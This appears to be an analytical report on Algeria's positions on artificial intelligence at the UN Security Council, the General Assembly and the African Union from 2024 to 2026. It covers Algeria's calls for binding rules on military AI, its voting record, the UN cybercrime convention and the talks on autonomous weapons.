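# Algeria's positions on artificial intelligence at the United Nations and the African Union

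## Where could Algeria speak and vote on AI, and what could those bodies decide?

Algeria sat on the United Nations (UN) Security Council in 2024 and 2025. The Council has 15 members and is the UN body mainly responsible for international peace and security. It met several times in those two years to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and Algeria used the meetings to ask for equal access to the technology and for binding rules on military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for any purpose from logistics and intelligence to weapons. Algeria also votes in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, and belongs to the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states.

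The Security Council can make decisions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are almost always nonbinding recommendations. This trade-off shapes much of the diplomacy over AI.

### What an elected member can do

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, but elected members have no veto. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a resolution of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Procedural questions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. A permanent member that opposed AI rules could therefore veto a resolution on AI, but not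 a proposal to discuss it.

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all members to carry out Security Council decisions. Once the Council finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, it can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. The Charter dates from 1945 and does not mention computers, but this is less of an obstacle than it looks because findings under Article 39 are political judgements more than legal ones, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. In 2014 the Council applied the phrase "threat to the peace" to the Ebola outbreak in Africa. It has also made general rules for all states, as in resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every government to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state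 groups. Some states objected that the Council was legislating for the world, but the resolution remains in force.

Elected members of the Security Council can also draft resolutions, though a permanent member can veto them. The ten elected members jointly wrote resolution 2728 of March 2024, which called for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan, and Algeria and Guyana were active in the group's negotiations on Gaza. By November 2025 the ten had put forward four drafts on Gaza, and the United States had vetoed three of them, according to Security Council Report's *From the Margins to the Center* (2025).

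Every member also takes a one-month turn as Council president and uses it to hold meetings on subjects of its choice. Algeria was president in January 2025, and the Council held no formal meeting on AI that month.

### The A3+

Three of the Security Council's ten elected seats go to African states, which work as a caucus called the A3. The caucus grew out of the Libyan war of 2011. The AU wanted a ceasefire and talks among Libyans, but the three African members then on the Council (Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa) voted for resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and opened the way to the NATO campaign that toppled the Libyan government. The AU concluded that a united African position might have changed the outcome. In December 2013 Algeria hosted a seminar in Algiers that laid the groundwork for the caucus. The seminar became a yearly event, the Oran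 Process, which prepares incoming African members for the Council.

The "plus" in A3+ is a Caribbean country. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines began joining the African members' statements in 2020, and Guyana took over that role for 2024 and 2025. In Algeria's first year, the A3+ consisted of Algeria, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone. Somalia then replaced Mozambique, and the African Union's *The A3 Plus Annual Retreat 2025 takes place in Georgetown, Guyana* (2025) lists the new members. Often one ambassador reads a statement for all four. Under the group's guiding principles of November 2023, Guyana speaks separately if it disagrees with the African members. The four can also block a draft by withholding their votes if three other members abstain or vote against it, because that leaves the draft one short of the nine votes it needs.

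On AI, however, each of the four made its own statement, at the Council's meeting of December 2024 and again in September 2025. Algeria's two statements therefore represent only its own position.

### The meetings on AI

The Council can adopt a resolution or a statement at a formal meeting, which has an adopted agenda and an official word-for-word record. An Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who held the first one in 1992, is an informal gathering that one or more Council members call on their own initiative, and it takes no decisions. Greece, France and the Republic of Korea organised the one on AI in April 2025. According to their concept note, *Harnessing safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI for the maintenance of international peace* (2025), they set aside three hours in a conference room, invited every UN member state, permanent observers and accredited non-governmental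 organisations, and asked speakers to keep to three minutes.

Arria-formula meetings are informal, which suits sensitive subjects. By Security Council Report's count, the Council has held 23 meetings on technology since 2016, and nearly two-thirds of them used this format. Four meetings matter most for Algeria's record on AI.

| Date | Convened by | Format | Who spoke for Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|
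| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Formal | Nobody; Algeria had not yet joined the Council |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal | Amar Bendjama, ambassador to the UN in New York |
| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France and South Korea | Arria-formula | A representative, unnamed in the transcript |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Formal, open to speakers from outside the Council | Ahmed Attaf, foreign minister |

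Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the three formal meetings were the only ones the Council had held on AI up to that point. An informal Arria-formula meeting in December 2023 dealt with AI and disinformation, and Switzerland organised another on science in May 2024, when Algeria was on the Council.

None of the four meetings produced a Council decision on AI. The official record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), held that December, contains two hours of speeches and no vote on any text. The closest to an outcome was a presidential statement that the Council issued at a separate meeting on science on 21 October 2024. Such statements need the consent of all 15 members, who then included Algeria. The Council undertook to consider more systematically how scientific advances affect peace and security, but the statement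 set no rules for AI.

### Whether AI belongs in the Council at all

The Council has no standing agenda item or regular report on technology, so AI comes up only when a member raises it. Members disagree about whether to change that.

Russia has been the firmest opponent of the Security Council taking up AI. According to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Arria formula meeting organized by Greece, France and the Republic of Korea*, which is not an official record, its representative argued that the use of AI is "not directly related to maintaining international peace and security" and so falls outside the Council's agenda. She added that the Council lacks the expertise. Russia preferred three other bodies: a UN working group on the security of information technology, the UN Disarmament Commission, and a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that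 select and attack targets without further human action. All three work by consensus, which in Russia's view ensures that the opinion of every state counts. Russia also expected that a narrow group of countries would decide which uses of AI count as responsible, and objected to this.

Part of this argument is persuasive, since the Security Council's fifteen members are a small group to settle a worldwide question. At the April meeting, Pakistan, which wanted guardrails on AI and feared an arms race, also asked for forums open to all states. Other members have worried that the Council would duplicate work that the General Assembly and specialist bodies already do.

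The claim that AI has no direct bearing on peace and security is harder to defend. In December 2024, Slovenia had already cited reports that AI was helping to pick targets in densely populated parts of Gaza, and Russia itself had agreed to the presidential statement on science two months earlier. Moving the subject to a consensus body would also give every state the power to block decisions, which Russia already has in the Council. Russia's ambassador conceded in December 2024 that the experts on autonomous weapons had not agreed even on basic terms, yet he called it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

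Slovenia made the opposite case most persistently. Its delegate said in April 2025 that AI and other new technologies needed "better representation on the Council's agenda". Slovenia made the fairly modest proposal that the Council include AI in the mandates and country files it already handles, and periodically review technological threats, as some of its committees do. It was also ready to have the Council recognise that AI in weapons must comply with international law. Switzerland wanted the Council to address AI systematically, and France suggested looking at AI in peacekeeping and in the monitoring of sanctions. A researcher from the UN's disarmament research institute proposed a yearly session on the state of the technology. Poland, which did not have a Council seat at the time, went further in September 2025, when its president said the Council could take the lead in writing rules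 for AI in armed conflict.

The American position changed in the middle of Algeria's term. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting and told members that they should "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". In April 2025 the new administration's representative warned that restricting AI development would "paralyze one of the most promising technologies seen in generations" and give the initiative to malicious actors who accept no such limits. In September the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the UN's press summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

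The United States' objection differed from Russia's. The United States was content for the Council to discuss AI and wanted peacekeepers to use it, but it opposed restrictions. Its warning concerned AI development in general, not military AI in particular. Still, a binding Council text on military AI would have needed both countries to hold back their vetoes, and in 2025 neither gave much reason to expect that.

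### What the General Assembly can decide

Russia's argument for universal forums is partly an argument for the General Assembly, where each state has one vote and none has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, but the Charter requires two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security. The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, without a vote. When a state requests a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each country voted, which makes the Assembly the best place to compare what a government says with how it votes.

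Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow the General Assembly to discuss issues and make recommendations. It can make binding decisions on the UN's internal business, such as the budget and elections, but a resolution on how governments should use AI creates no legal duty by itself, however large the majority. The Assembly can also create institutions by resolution, and in August 2025 it set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance.

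The General Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty. Algeria chaired the committee that negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. When the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states signed it. It will bind only the states that ratify it, and only after 40 have done so. A treaty on military AI could be negotiated the same way, without going through the Security Council, but the major military powers could decline to join.

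### How the African Union adopts a strategy

The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat in Addis Ababa, usually drafts AU strategies with experts. A specialised committee of ministers responsible for the field then reviews the draft. It goes next to the Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, and sometimes on to the Assembly of heads of state, the AU's highest body. The Council and the Assembly both seek consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they don't reach it. The Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy, the AU's plan for developing and governing AI in Africa, in July 2024.

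Such a strategy guides governments and the Commission. It is not a treaty, and a member state that ignores it breaks no law.

Another organ, the AU Peace and Security Council, handles conflict and security. Like the UN Security Council, it has 15 members, but none of them has a veto. Unlike the UN Security Council, it adopted a text on AI, a communiqué of 13 June 2024 that Sierra Leone's representative cited at the New York meeting that December.

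### Algeria's UN offices since 2025

Algeria's Security Council term ended on 31 December 2025, and Liberia, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo hold the African seats in 2026. Algeria can still ask to speak at the Council's open debates but cannot vote. AL24 News' *Algeria Elected Vice-Chair of United Nations NGO Committee Bureau for 2026* reports that Algeria is vice-chair for 2026 of the committee that reviews non-governmental organisations' applications for accreditation. In April 2026 the Permanent Mission of Algeria to the UN announced the country's election to the governing bodies of the Peacebuilding and Statistical Commissions.

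Bendjama holds the most prominent post, the presidency of the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), until July 2027. ECOSOC elected him by acclamation on 23 July 2026 for its 2027 session, according to IISD's *ECOSOC Commences 2027 Cycle Under Algeria’s Presidency* (2026). The African ambassadors in New York had endorsed him unanimously in June, and he had been one of four vice-presidents over the previous year. ECOSOC has 54 members and oversees the UN's work on development. It cannot make binding rules on military AI, and is a more natural place to raise the AI divide, the gap between countries that have computing power, data and AI skills and those that do not. UN News' *World News in Brief* (2026) reported that Bendjama's priorities include inclusivity and faster progress on the UN's development goals.

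## What did Algeria ask the Security Council to do about AI?

Ambassador Amar Bendjama delivered Algeria's first statement on AI to the Security Council on 19 December 2024, and Algeria made two more over the following nine months. In all three, Algeria asked for help for developing countries and for rules on military AI, but each time it worded the request on military AI differently and would have required something different of states.

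### December 2024: three challenges and five measures

Bendjama began with three challenges. The AI divide, he said, threatened the sovereignty and security of developing countries as well as their economies. AI-powered attacks and manipulated information could cross borders and damage societies. And AI systems deployed without adequate safeguards could escalate conflicts. He then proposed five measures, which the UN Security Council's official record gives in full:

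- international mechanisms for expertise in AI security, with developing countries as "equal architects"
- a global framework for responsible AI that balances national sovereignty with international cooperation
- training programmes in AI and in assessing its security risks
- transparent protocols for cooperation on AI safety
- digital infrastructure, and support for developing countries in writing AI strategies

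Bendjama did not say who would pay for the training or the infrastructure. At the same meeting, Guyana backed a global fund for AI that the Secretary-General's advisory body had proposed.

After presenting the five measures, Bendjama made a separate appeal for "a binding framework" to stop armed forces from misusing AI in breach of international law, including international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. He wanted it "not tomorrow, not next year, but now".

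Ecuador and Mozambique also called for legally binding rules. Ecuador wanted a framework on the design and use of autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than Algeria's. Mozambique wanted standards for the use of AI in armed conflict, and did not limit them to uses that are already unlawful.

### April 2025: the binding framework moves up

At the Arria-formula meeting in April, Algeria's representative repeated most of this programme. The binding framework was now one of the five measures, replacing the global framework for responsible AI. Algeria also said more clearly that the duty would fall on states. In the United Nations transcript, the framework is one "requiring states to refrain" from using military AI in ways that violate international law.

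Algeria cited General Assembly resolution 79/239 for the principle that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI systems, from design to retirement.

Algeria's other addition in April was to call AI-powered disinformation a significant threat to peacekeeping operations. In December Bendjama had spoken of manipulated information only in general terms. This was a sensible subject to raise, because the Council gives peacekeepers their mandates. A UN communications official had just told the meeting that false stories about peace operations endanger staff and make their work harder. But Algeria offered no specific remedy, whereas Guyana suggested training peacekeepers to recognise and respond to disinformation.

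### September 2025: from "binding" to "clear"

Foreign minister Ahmed Attaf replaced the five measures with three concerns: sovereignty, security and development. He presented them as conditions for the success of the General Assembly's new dialogue on AI governance. He did not ask the Security Council for a decision.

Attaf wanted "clear rules" for military and security uses of AI, to restrain a new arms race. He also wanted to keep advanced arms away from non-state armed groups, and said that a human must always make the decision to use lethal force. On development, he asked for equal access to AI technologies, gave figures on Africa's digital infrastructure, and rejected the use of the continent as a testing ground.

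The word "binding" does not appear in the UN's transcript of his speech. That transcript, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), is machine-made and misspells Attaf's name, so its wording may not be exact. But the Algerian broadcaster AL24 News also quotes "clear rules" in its report of the speech, *UNSC*, so a transcription error is unlikely.

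The difference could matter because governments can write clear rules into a voluntary declaration. Nearly 60 of them had already endorsed American guidelines on military AI that create no legal duties. But the wording by itself is weak evidence of a change in policy. Attaf did not say that Algeria had given up on binding law, and he may simply have chosen a looser phrase in a short speech that covered three large subjects.

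| Subject | December 2024 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Binding framework against misuse that violates international law | Binding framework requiring states to refrain from such uses | "Clear rules", also covering the security domain |
| Lethal force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A human must decide |
| Non-state armed groups | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Must not obtain advanced arms |
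| AI divide | A matter of sovereignty and security | The same | A development concern; equal access |
| Disinformation | A general threat | A threat to peacekeeping | Not mentioned |
| AI safety protocols | Transparent | Transparent, and respectful of national development priorities | Not mentioned |
| Infrastructure and training | Requested | Requested | Requested |
| Cybercrime convention | Proof that states can agree | The same | A legal basis for sovereignty over data |

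### Would a binding framework change anything?

As Algeria worded it in December and April, the framework has an obvious weakness because it would prohibit uses of military AI that are already illegal under international law. An army that deliberately attacks civilians commits a crime whether or not it used software to choose the target. Switzerland told the December meeting that the existing legal framework is "fully applicable to AI", and Bendjama agreed that international law was "not optional in this new frontier".

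A new treaty would therefore add little unless it gave states new duties. Secretary-General António Guterres named some in September 2025: legal reviews, human accountability and strong safeguards against misuse. In a legal review, a government checks whether a weapon's use would be unlawful before adopting it. Parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including Algeria, must already do this for new weapons. But the United States never ratified the protocol, and the text does not specify what to do about software that changes after an army has adopted it. A treaty could require a new review after each major update. This would fit Algeria's insistence on the whole life cycle, but none of Algeria's statements mentioned legal reviews.

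Algeria also did not propose any way to verify compliance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the September debate that agreements on AI need to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other. Researchers are still working on the software and hardware needed for verification. The "transparent protocols" that Algeria wanted in its first two statements concerned cooperation on AI safety, which is much less demanding than opening military systems to inspection. Inspections would also be hard to reconcile with Algeria's emphasis on sovereignty.

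The one new duty Algeria specified was human control over lethal force, and it did so only in September. International humanitarian law limits whom armed forces may attack and requires precautions, but no treaty expressly states that a person must make each decision to use lethal force. In the UN transcript of Attaf's speech, that decision must be made strictly by a human, while AL24 News reports a call for "human oversight". An air-defence system that fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it would arguably satisfy the AL24 version but not the UN one.

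Even under the stricter version, an operator who approves a machine's suggested target after a few seconds has formally taken the decision. Attaf did not say how much time or information the operator would need. Panama's foreign minister went somewhat further in the same debate, asking for "effective human control", traceable systems and independent audits.

Algeria's demand about non-state armed groups was probably the best suited to the Council's powers. Resolution 1540 requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, and the Council could in principle require the same for AI-enabled weapons. This would be harder to enforce, since software is easy to copy and, as Guyana pointed out in September, autonomous weapons are cheap and easy to produce. Algeria did not propose such a resolution.

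There is still a decent case for putting existing law into a treaty. The General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 then defined the crime and obliged states to punish it. Governments agree that the law of war applies to AI but not on how it applies, such as how reliable a targeting system must be before a commander may use it. Pakistan asked states in April to clarify how international law applies, and Guyana had earlier quoted Guterres's view that new technologies were "exposing the insufficiency of existing governance frameworks". A treaty could settle some of these points and require governments to report regularly on what they have done.

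Codification also has risks. Negotiators may end up with a weaker rule than the one they started from, and a government that stays out may argue that the new text shows the old law did not cover AI. These risks seem worth taking for a treaty that imposes real duties, but not for one that merely repeats that states must obey the law. Algeria's statements do not make clear which kind of treaty it had in mind. None of them included a draft, a date for negotiations or a way to decide whether a state had broken the rules.

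### The cybercrime convention as a model

Algeria pointed to the UN Convention against Cybercrime as evidence that states could agree on a treaty. Bendjama told the Council that the committee's approval of the draft, under an Algerian chair, showed that "meaningful multilateral action is not just possible — it is imperative". The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote five days later, and in April Algeria cited the adoption as proof that countries can still work together.

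The idea for the UN cybercrime convention came from Russia, whose first proposals alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies, according to Propp (2026), *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The General Assembly set up the negotiating committee in December 2019, and the talks ran from 2022 to 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. Russia wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but it covers hacking and fraud instead, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

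The convention requires its parties to criminalize such acts, along with offences like the online sexual exploitation of children. It also requires them to help each other with extradition and electronic evidence. The duty to share evidence covers any offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, including offences unrelated to cybercrime.

Human rights groups object mainly to this last part. Particle News' *More Than 60 Countries Sign First U.N. Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi* lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, among the critics. Some governments punish homosexuality or criticism of the authorities with long prison terms, and could use the treaty to ask other countries for data about such "offenders". Critics also fear that loosely worded hacking offences could be used to prosecute journalists and security researchers.

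Supporters reply that criminals operate across borders while police powers stop at them. Agusman and Rosandry (2026) make this argument for ratification in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* quotes Ghada Waly, then head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, calling the convention "a vital tool to fight back together". Many developing countries also hope for help in investigating online crime.

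Supporters can point to human rights protections in the convention's text. Article 6 rules out any reading of the convention that permits suppressing freedoms such as expression, and a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. These protections are real, but they depend on the government that receives the request, and two governments that both jail dissidents would have little reason to refuse each other.

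Outside scrutiny is also in doubt. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that states at a January 2026 session could not agree on rules for civil society's part in meetings of the treaty's members. The disputed proposals include restrictions on mentioning the situation in particular countries. In January 2027 governments will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

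The convention only partly supports Algeria's case that treaties are possible. It shows that rivals such as Russia and the United States can accept a common text, but bringing that text into force has proved harder. After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime predicted that it "should not take long" to reach the 40 ratifications needed. By 4 December 2026, Propp counted 96 signatures but only three ratifications, and the United States had not signed.

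The three ratifying states are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Algeria led the convention's negotiation and signed it on the first day, but has not ratified it. All three ratifying states have opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected three articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

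Bendjama wanted a framework for military AI "now", but military AI would also be a harder subject than cybercrime. The cybercrime convention is aimed mostly at private criminals, whom most governments want to catch. A treaty on military AI would restrict the governments' own armed forces, and each would worry that its rivals were cheating. The cybercrime negotiators also had a model in the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. Even so, their convention is not in force seven years after the General Assembly started the process.

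In September 2025 Attaf also said the convention could be a legal basis for the sovereignty of states over their data and for protecting them against cyberattacks. The text gives this some support. Article 5 protects state sovereignty and forbids one state to exercise police powers on another's territory unless the other state's law permits it. The convention also requires governments to give their own investigators powers to obtain data.

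But the same treaty requires governments to help foreign investigators obtain evidence, so it limits a state's control over data as well as supporting it. It does not regulate where companies store data or whether they may use a country's data to train AI. It offers little protection against cyberattacks by foreign governments, which are unlikely to extradite their own officers. The treaty will not take effect until 37 more states ratify it.

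### The four-country statement

On 31 December 2025, the last day of Algeria's term on the Security Council, four other members (Denmark, Greece, France and Slovenia) issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025). Slovenia, whose term ended the same day, had initiated the statement. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports that the four recognised both the promise and the risks of AI and stressed that its use must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. They also undertook to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate, meaning they would keep the subject under review.

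The statement takes no direct position on AI governance, so it does not call for a binding framework. Pytlak sees this as deliberate because it lets interested members follow AI's effects on security without first deciding whether the Council should govern the technology. The statement commits only the four countries that issued it.

Algeria was not among them, but nothing on the public record shows that it refused to join or that Slovenia asked it to. Ten other members were also absent, including South Korea, which had organised the September debate and so is unlikely to have objected to the Council discussing AI.

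## How has Algeria voted on AI in the General Assembly?

Algeria has supported both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, from 2024 and 2025, and a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. None of the three creates the binding rules that Algeria requested in the Security Council. In 2025, Algeria abstained on five paragraphs of the military AI resolution and sponsored neither that resolution nor the nuclear one.

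The General Assembly usually votes on a draft resolution twice, first in one of its six main committees, to which every member state belongs, and then in a plenary meeting, often a few weeks later. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second Committee with economic questions. Committee records can reveal more about a state's position, because states frequently vote in committee on single paragraphs as well as on the whole text.

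| Resolution | Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Probably in favour |
| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Probably in favour |
| 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 | In favour |
| 80/23 | 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | In favour in committee |
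| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | In favour or absent |
| 80/58 | 1 December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | In favour in committee |
| Draft, Second Committee | Late November 2026 | Governance of non-military AI | 79–57–47 | Not named in news reports |

The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records Algeria's yes votes on military AI and on nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names every state that opposed or abstained on military AI and on autonomous weapons at the plenary meeting that followed. Algeria is not among them, so it either voted yes or missed the votes. Its long-standing wish to ban autonomous weapons suggests that it supported the two earlier resolutions on them.

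### What the military AI resolutions require

Resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The draft warned of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to non-state groups, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Attaf raised the arms race and the spread to non-state groups in the Security Council the following September. The resolution encourages states to address these problems, but does not require any army to change its practices, and asks the Secretary-General for a report on states' views.

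Resolution 80/58 moved the discussion to Geneva by setting up informal exchanges there on the Secretary-General's report, existing and emerging proposals for rules, and next steps. Algeria could present its proposed binding framework at these exchanges, but they cannot adopt one.

Algeria voted for resolution 79/239 five days after Bendjama called for a binding framework. The two positions are compatible, since a government that wants a treaty can accept a discussion as a first step. But 158 other states also voted yes, and only Russia and North Korea voted no, so the vote is weak evidence of how much Algeria wants binding rules.

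Sponsorship is a slightly better measure of commitment than voting. In 2025, 64 states sponsored the draft on military AI, including five African states (Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tunisia) but not Algeria. In the same session, Algeria did sponsor other disarmament drafts, on nuclear disarmament, an arms race in outer space, and help for victims of nuclear weapons. Its decision not to sponsor the AI draft does not prove indifference, because China and India also voted for that text without sponsoring it. Still, Algeria had asked for a binding framework a year earlier, so it might have been expected to join the sponsors or offer a stronger draft.

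### Algeria's five abstentions

The First Committee voted separately on fourteen paragraphs of the 2025 draft resolution on military AI. Algeria voted for nine and abstained on the other five. Three of the five are in the preamble, which gives the resolution's background and reasons, and two are operative paragraphs, which contain its requests and decisions.

| Paragraph | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining with Algeria |
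|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, 3 | 148–2–7 | Iran, Russia | Belarus, Israel, Mexico, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, United States |
| Preamble, 9 | 149–2–7 | Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| Preamble, 10 | 147–2–8 | Iran, Russia | Argentina, Belarus, Ethiopia, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, United States |
| Operative, 7 | 144–3–9 | Iran, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Cuba, Ethiopia, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Sudan |
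| Operative, 8 | 147–3–4 | Iran, Russia, United States | Belarus, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

On three of these paragraphs, Algeria was the only African state to abstain. It then voted for the whole text, while Belarus, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, as they had on all fourteen paragraphs.

The United Nations list identifies the paragraphs by number and gives no reasons for the votes. A state may abstain because a paragraph goes too far or not far enough, and Algeria's reason cannot be inferred from which other states abstained. The abstainers on the third paragraph of the preamble included Mexico, a leading supporter of a treaty on autonomous weapons, as well as Israel and the United States, which have opposed one.

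Algeria also abstains on individual paragraphs in other fields. It abstained on at least four paragraphs of Japan's 2025 draft on nuclear disarmament. Its abstentions on military AI may therefore reflect its usual practice in disarmament diplomacy more than any doubt about AI rules. The two operative paragraphs matter most because they concern what the resolution does and more than 140 states supported them.

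### The American reversal

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the 2025 one. The American delegation again objected to "centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, connects this to President Donald Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI.

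The United States objected broadly and strongly to the resolution, even though its main practical step was to arrange discussions in Geneva. Of the fourteen paragraphs on which the committee voted separately, the United States supported one, abstained on five and opposed eight.

Algeria did not follow the United States, and neither did most other countries, since the yes votes rose from 159 to 167. China, France and the United Kingdom also voted for the 2025 text in committee, while the other two permanent members of the Security Council, Russia and the United States, opposed it. A large majority in the General Assembly can keep military AI under discussion without those two, but a treaty that neither joins would not cover two of the armed forces that Algeria presumably most wants to restrain.

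### AI in nuclear command systems

Algeria's vote on nuclear weapons fits its speeches better. Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, which demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. This is close to Attaf's demand for human control over lethal force. In committee, Algeria voted for the draft as a whole and for both paragraphs that were voted on separately.

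The resolution is weak because none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it in committee. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Its supporters, including Algeria, have no nuclear weapons, so they give up nothing by making the demand.

A government could vote no and still oppose letting software launch a nuclear weapon. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents made a similar statement in November 2024. But those were voluntary political commitments. The resolution would have other states judge whether they are adequate, and it covers communications and warning as well as the decision to fire. AI may well enter communications and warning first, and an error there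 could mislead a human who still formally has control.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons come closer to a treaty than its resolutions on military AI in general. The first, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The second mandated talks in New York in 2025 that were open to every state. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that these were the first such talks on the subject. In the November 2024 committee vote, 161 states supported the draft, three opposed it and 13 abstained.

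The third resolution, 80/57, asks the countries in the Geneva talks to finish a set of elements for an international instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Algeria is a party to the treaty. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017, after informal meetings that began in 2014. The elements cover matters such as which systems to prohibit and what control humans must keep over the rest. The group's mandate leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

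Algeria's own position on autonomous weapons is older and firmer than its statements on military AI. By 2020 it was one of about 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries that includes Algeria, has also called for a legally binding instrument at the Geneva talks, but the group's position doesn't show what Algeria does by itself.

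A ban on autonomous weapons would cover less than the framework Algeria described to the Security Council. It would not apply to most military AI, including software that analyses intelligence or suggests targets to an officer. But it would be stricter, because it would forbid a type of weapon outright, whereas the framework would forbid only uses that already break the law. Algeria has never explained in the Council how the two fit together. It probably wants a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and legal limits on other military AI.

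Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the Geneva group was due to report to the convention's review conference that November. Russia, Israel and the United States, all parties to the convention, voted against resolution 80/57. The group works by consensus, so a text strong enough to satisfy Algeria would have needed all three to agree.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid that obstacle by negotiating elsewhere, either through the General Assembly or in a separate conference of willing states. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in such a conference, after talks under the same Geneva convention had produced only weaker limits. Algeria joined the landmine treaty and cleared the mines that French forces had laid along its borders during the war of independence. It has not joined the 2008 convention on cluster munitions,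 which was negotiated in a similar way. Its record therefore does not make clear whether it would accept a ban on autonomous weapons if the major military powers rejected it.

The General Assembly has continued to consider autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to refer to a further committee vote in autumn 2026. If so, support remains broad but has barely grown since the 2024 committee vote.

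### Resolutions adopted without a vote

The General Assembly adopted three other resolutions on AI by consensus, which shows only that Algeria was willing to let them pass. Sponsoring one would have been stronger evidence of support, but still weak, because so many countries sponsored them.

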